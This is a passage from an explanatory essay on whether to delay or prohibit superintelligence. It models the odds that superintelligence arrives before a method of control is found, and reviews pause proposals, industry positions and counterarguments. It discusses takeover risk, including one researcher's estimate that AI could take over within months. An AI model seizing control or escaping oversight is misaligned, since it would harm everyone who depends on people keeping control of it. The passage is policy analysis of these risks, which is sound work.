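The same calculation with later arrival dates shows the effect of delaying superintelligence while research on control continues.

| Delay to superintelligence | Chance that it comes before a method of control |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 10 years | 58% |
| 20 years | 42% |
| 30 years | 30% |

All the benefit of the ten-year delay comes from the case in which superintelligence was five years away. The delay moves its arrival from year 5 to year 15, so a method found in year 10 would be in time. Someone certain of the five-year date would expect the delay to cut the risk from 100 to 70 per cent, while someone certain of the 40-year date would expect no benefit. Forecasts therefore matter for policy, even though they don't show whether the danger is real.

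No delay can reduce the risk below 30 per cent, the chance that people never find a method of control. If no method can exist, a delay of fixed length only postpones the danger, but it still benefits the people who live through the extra years and gives everyone more time to decide not to build superintelligence.

The least realistic assumption is that the arrival of AI and the discovery of a solution are independent. Agar thinks that delaying AI would also delay the solution. If a ten-year pause set back control research by ten years, the chance would stay at 67 per cent. If researchers used the pause to study existing models and found a method sooner as a result, the chance could fall below 58 per cent.

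Yudkowsky believes people get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. If he is right, extra time would also be less useful, because any retries during a pause would have to be on weaker systems.

### Prohibition, pacing or neither

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. According to The Decoder, Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense".

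A prohibition that lasts until a condition is met works differently from a fixed delay. In the example, if everyone obeyed a prohibition that lasted until people had a method of control, the chance of superintelligence coming first would fall to zero. If no such method could exist, nobody would ever build superintelligence. But if the prohibition collapsed after 20 years, it would have the same effect as a 20-year delay, and the chance would be 42 per cent. Requiring public support addresses a different problem, since even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could cause the unemployment and inequality that Harris fears.

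The institute had already asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI research in 2023, but according to The Decoder, its letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, according to CBS News.

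ETV Bharat noted that Amodei made his appeal for pacing while METR was finding that his own company had nearly doubled its speed. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because if a rival is only a month behind, a company that stops alone delays superintelligence by about a month. But it means that until the others agree to slow down too, a company gives up very little by supporting pacing.

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Paul Christiano, who once argued that early failures were weak evidence that alignment is hard, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

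One serious argument against slowing down AI development is that a delay would harm people whom AI could have helped. Etzioni complained in 2016 that gloomy predictions overlook what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense, because cheap electricity is no reason for nuclear engineers to stop studying meltdowns. That is a good answer to people who oppose research on the risks, but not to people who oppose a delay, because a delay would postpone the benefits.

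About 60 million people die each year, so if a safe superintelligence could prevent one death in ten, delaying it for ten years would lead to up to 60 million preventable deaths. In the example, the delay also makes superintelligence 9 percentage points less likely to come first. If superintelligence coming first always killed all 8 billion people, that reduction would save roughly 720 million lives on average, a strong case for delay. If it killed everyone only one time in ten, the figure would be 72 million, and the choice would be close even without counting the risk that the pause fails. Counting future generations as well would favour caution much more strongly, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

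Ng argues that large AI companies exaggerate the risks to obtain regulation that protects them from competitors, according to The AI Wire's summary of an interview, *Andrew Ng* (2026). Companies do have that incentive, since a limit on new models would benefit whoever already had the best one. But that incentive doesn't explain why academics such as Russell raised the same concerns before these companies had much to protect, or why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

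Fear of losing a race to China is another reason to keep going. But Chinese opinion isn't uniform. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should be the top priority, though he doesn't speak for the government. The race argument also assumes that the leader can keep its lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model.
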